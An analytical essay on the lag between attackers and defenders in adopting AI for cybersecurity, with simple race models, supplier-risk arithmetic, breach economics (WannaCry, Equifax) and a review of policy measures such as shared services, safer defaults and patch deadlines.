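With the original average attack time of 48 hours, attackers beat ordinary defenders 39% of the time and AI-integrated defenders 12% of the time. When the average falls to 12 hours, those figures rise to 86% and 39%. AI-integrated defenders respond four times as fast as ordinary ones, so when attacks also become four times as fast, they lose as often as ordinary defenders did before. Across all defenders, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 70%. The next table shows how halving or doubling each number on its own changes that 70%.

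| Change | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| AI-integrated defenders respond in 3 hours instead of 6 | 63% |
| Ordinary defenders respond in 12 hours instead of 24 | 55% |
| Share of defenders with integrated AI doubles to 72% | 53% |
| Average attack takes 24 hours instead of 12 | 48% |

Attack time matters most because slowing the attacker helps every defender, so Lohn's built-in delays are more valuable than they may seem. Halving the response time of ordinary defenders is almost as good as doubling the share that have integrated AI. A company might halve its own response time by paying for overnight cover and giving analysts authority to isolate computers. Doubling the share would take more than five years at the rate the SANS surveys recorded, which was six or seven percentage points a year.

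The 36% probably overstates how many defenders respond faster because of AI. A SOC that uses AI only to draft reports counts as having a defined workflow, but it doesn't contain attacks any faster. If only half of the 36% could respond in 6 hours, 82% of defenders would lose in the first version of the race. Both versions also assume that every defender eventually notices the attack. A SOC whose AI wrongly closes the first alert could respond more slowly than one without AI.

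MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects to the idea of a race. Its author, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out that malicious software has spread by itself since 1988, and argues that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks need no AI. WannaCry supports this, since it could not infect a computer that had installed Microsoft's patch, however fast it spread. Response time still matters, because attackers also use stolen passwords and flaws that have no patch yet. But a company that is behind on patches would be unwise to buy an AI investigation agent before catching up.

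### Attackers can fail cheaply, but defenders can share

Attackers can adopt a new AI tool without going through procurement, getting an auditor's approval or guaranteeing that anyone's systems will keep running. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) lists usability, availability, regulation and running costs among the constraints that only defenders face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because they lack standard methods of quality assurance.

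Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gives a deeper reason in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. As Martin reports, Chismon says attacks give an AI clear feedback because a method of breaking in either works or doesn't, while defensive work often provides no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a defensive mistake happens on the live system and could take down the VPN. Chismon adds that some directors consider an outage equally bad whether an intruder or their own security team caused it, and the security team is the one they can call to complain. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

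If Chismon is right, some of the lag is sensible caution that better models alone won't remove. But the argument is strongest for actions such as changing a firewall or isolating a server. It doesn't explain why a SOC would take a year to approve a read-only agent. Chismon also recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summaries of threat intelligence, and judging riskier ones by factors such as their reach and how easily staff can reverse them.

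Unreliable AI could also deter attackers, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that any reluctance will be temporary. Early phishing kits were unreliable too, and criminals still made money from them. The rapid spread of ARTEX fits that prediction.

Defenders have advantages of their own. They can see all of their systems, while an intruder has to explore them without setting off an alert. Defenders can also share their work. When a software company fixes a flaw, every customer can install the fix, and when a cloud provider fixes its own servers, customers usually don't have to do anything. Attackers who keep their methods secret from each other have to repeat much of each other's work.

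Managed detection and response spreads the benefit in the same way. If half of the ordinary defenders in the first version of the race hire a provider that uses AI to respond in 6 hours, the share that loses falls from 64% to 32%, even though none of those customers has integrated any AI. Surveys of whether AI is part of a company's own operations could miss this protection entirely. The provider still needs the customer's logs and permission to act, and it can't monitor a server that the customer has forgotten.

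Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders give some evidence that attackers have no overwhelming advantage. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 exercises in which defensive agents patched 54.3% of flaws and attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 exercises could easily miss a real advantage for either side. Both sides also had an agent from the start, so the exercises show what defense might look like after adoption, not during the lag.

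A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that automation is often most disruptive before defenders adapt. Hacking tools such as Metasploit caused alarm in the 2000s, but serious defenders began using them to test their own systems. If AI follows the same course, the length of the dangerous period depends on how quickly defenders adopt it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, both sides' capabilities grow, and attackers' advantage in the most damaging system-wide events compounds over time. The two views may apply to different organizations, since serious defenders could adapt while those that don't leave the whole system exposed.

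### The average defender or the weakest supplier?

Murphy and Stone (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025) describe organizations that don't adapt as "trailing-edge": they run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Such companies are far from deciding whether to let an AI agent disable accounts.

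Many organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each extra attack cheaper, letting less skilled people attack and hiding clues to who was responsible. They also expect attackers to turn published patches into working attacks sooner, so a company that only reaches today's best practice could still be too slow. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, also describes the progress of AI models as changing the risk for all organizations.

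Whether the average or the weakest organization matters more depends on what the attacker wants. The average is informative about total losses across a country, because those depend on how many organizations are weak. But a spy who wants one company's secrets can target the weakest supplier with access to them.

Suppose a company gives ten suppliers access to its systems, and each has a 5% chance of facing a serious attack in a given year. If 64% of suppliers would lose to such an attack, as in the race, each has a 3.2% chance of being breached, and the chance of at least one breach among the ten is about 28%. Integrating AI into the company's own SOC would not change that figure, but if half of all suppliers integrated AI, it would fall to about 22%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because not every breach at a supplier reaches its customers, and suppliers that share software may be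 breached together. But for a company with many connected suppliers, the weak ones could easily matter more than its own average response time. The company can reduce this risk itself by limiting what each supplier can reach.

Suppliers can also delay repairs. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, had a simple fix that makers of web servers and browsers could apply quickly. But owners of equipment such as industrial control systems, even those with an excellent security operations center, had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. That took weeks, and where the manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never arrived.

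### Who pays for a slow defender?

WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' Bitcoin address. The attackers' income is therefore a poor guide to how much it would have been worth spending to stop them. Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the security decisions, including patients of Britain's National Health Service, which the attack badly disrupted for a day.

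A company can avoid most of the cost of a breach even when it pays compensation. In 2017, for example, attackers took records on about 148 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Equifax lost its chief executive and two other senior officers, rebuilt its security division, and later paid at least $380 million to compensate users. That is about $2.57 per person affected, and someone whose identity is stolen can lose far more.

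A company can behave rationally and still spend too little on security. Suppose a security program costs $1 million a year and prevents an average of $700,000 in losses to the company and $800,000 to its customers. The company would lose $300,000 a year by buying it, even though society as a whole would gain $500,000. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, argued in an interview with Computer Weekly that companies "by and large, try to behave rationally". If so, changing what they pay for a breach will achieve more than lecturing them about risk.

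If AI makes attacks frequent enough to raise the company's expected loss by half, to $1,050,000, the program becomes worth buying even if nothing else changes. But Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest only after a damaging attack, when others are trying to hire the same scarce specialists and improvements to old systems may take years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

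### What could shorten the lag?

Some measures help defenders adopt AI sooner, while others protect organizations that won't adopt it soon. Only a few of these measures have evidence of an effect, and most of that evidence is about repairing software.

| Measure | Whom it could help first | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early or restricted access to models | Companies with staff to use them | More fixes at some large vendors, but no measured effect on how fast SOCs respond |
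| Shared services | Organizations without their own specialists | Vendors' figures for existing services, no results yet from Britain's planned one |
| Public funding | Developers of security tools, or organizations that can't afford defense | Working prototypes, but little evidence about adoption |
| Safer defaults | Customers who never change their settings | Indirect, because basic protections stop many common attacks |
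| Patch deadlines | Users of the affected software | Most vendors meet one strict deadline, but there is no comparison group |

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos 5.2 is the latest attempt to give defenders a head start. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Glasswing, the earlier Mythos program, helped some large vendors release far more fixes than usual, but open-source projects struggled to handle the reports.

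Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that a head start helps defenders most when attackers' tools find the same flaws as their own, and automated tools may overlap in this way. If the open model that attackers download six months later would find mostly what Mythos has already found, every flaw that vendors fix and users patch in those months is one the attackers can't use. The head start helps less if the newer model finds different flaws. Anthropic or an outside lab could test for overlap by running a later open model on software that Mythos has already searched.

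Early access helps a SOC much less if it needs more than six months to integrate a model. Access can also be revoked, a risk that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns about as countries increasingly rely on frontier models for defense. A hospital or government agency that depends on a restricted model therefore needs a tested replacement. A smaller model running on its own computers might be enough for some jobs, since *Certifying Ghosts* cites one that matched a frontier model's defensive results.

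Shared services look better suited to organizations that lag behind, because one skilled team can do the work for thousands of them. Microsoft's automatic containment already works this way, though the figures on its success come from Microsoft. Britain announced a more ambitious plan in July 2026. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" ones would defend against threats in real time.

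The plan depends on AI that is reliable enough to act on other people's live systems, which Chismon calls an unsolved problem. A shared service also concentrates risk. Lohn warns against giving one AI system so much information or control that it becomes an unusually valuable target. One faulty decision could also disrupt thousands of organizations at once. The service could start with read-only searches for exposed systems, which would help many organizations while the reliability problem remains unsolved.

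Public money can produce tools, as DARPA's contest for automatic repair showed. Lohn recommends funding live patching, which updates a system without restarting it, and provable security, which uses mathematics to rule out certain flaws. Live patching addresses one reason organizations delay updates, the need to take systems offline. Grants to weak organizations would target the lag more directly, but the shortage of security staff could limit how much the money buys.

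Security investment may also work better when organizations choose it than when it is required. Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 health care study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that voluntary investment made before an attack was the strongest indicator of good security results. The study doesn't show that requirements fail, because well-run hospitals may be both more likely to invest voluntarily and better at security. But it is a reason to check the results of requirements after introducing them.

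Safer defaults need no decision from the customer. A vendor can switch on two-factor authentication, automatic updates or limits on mass file encryption for everyone, and let customers with a good reason switch them off. This could reach many of the 60% of British businesses that had not adopted two-factor authentication. The NCSC says basic practices would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen with current AI tools, which is indirect but encouraging evidence for this approach. Vendors could measure the effect of a default by introducing it to customers in random order and comparing how many accounts attackers take over with and without it.

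There is some evidence that deadlines get software makers to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. By its own count, makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws in time, including cases where they got a short extension. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many they would have fixed without a deadline. Ninety days may also be too long now that AI can find the same flaw sooner, but a much shorter deadline would be hard on volunteers who already have a backlog.

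Deadlines for installing patches are harder to enforce, because an organization can believe it has met one when it hasn't. Equifax learned of the flaw in March 2017, told its staff and finished its patching within days, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax didn't notice until late July. Without an accurate inventory of its systems, Equifax would probably have counted as compliant with a two-week patching deadline. An audit had recommended such an inventory and automatic patching years earlier, but the company had not acted on the advice. Murphy and Stone suggest that AI could now build the inventory from logs and network traffic. This modest, read-only use of AI might have helped Equifax more than a faster investigation.
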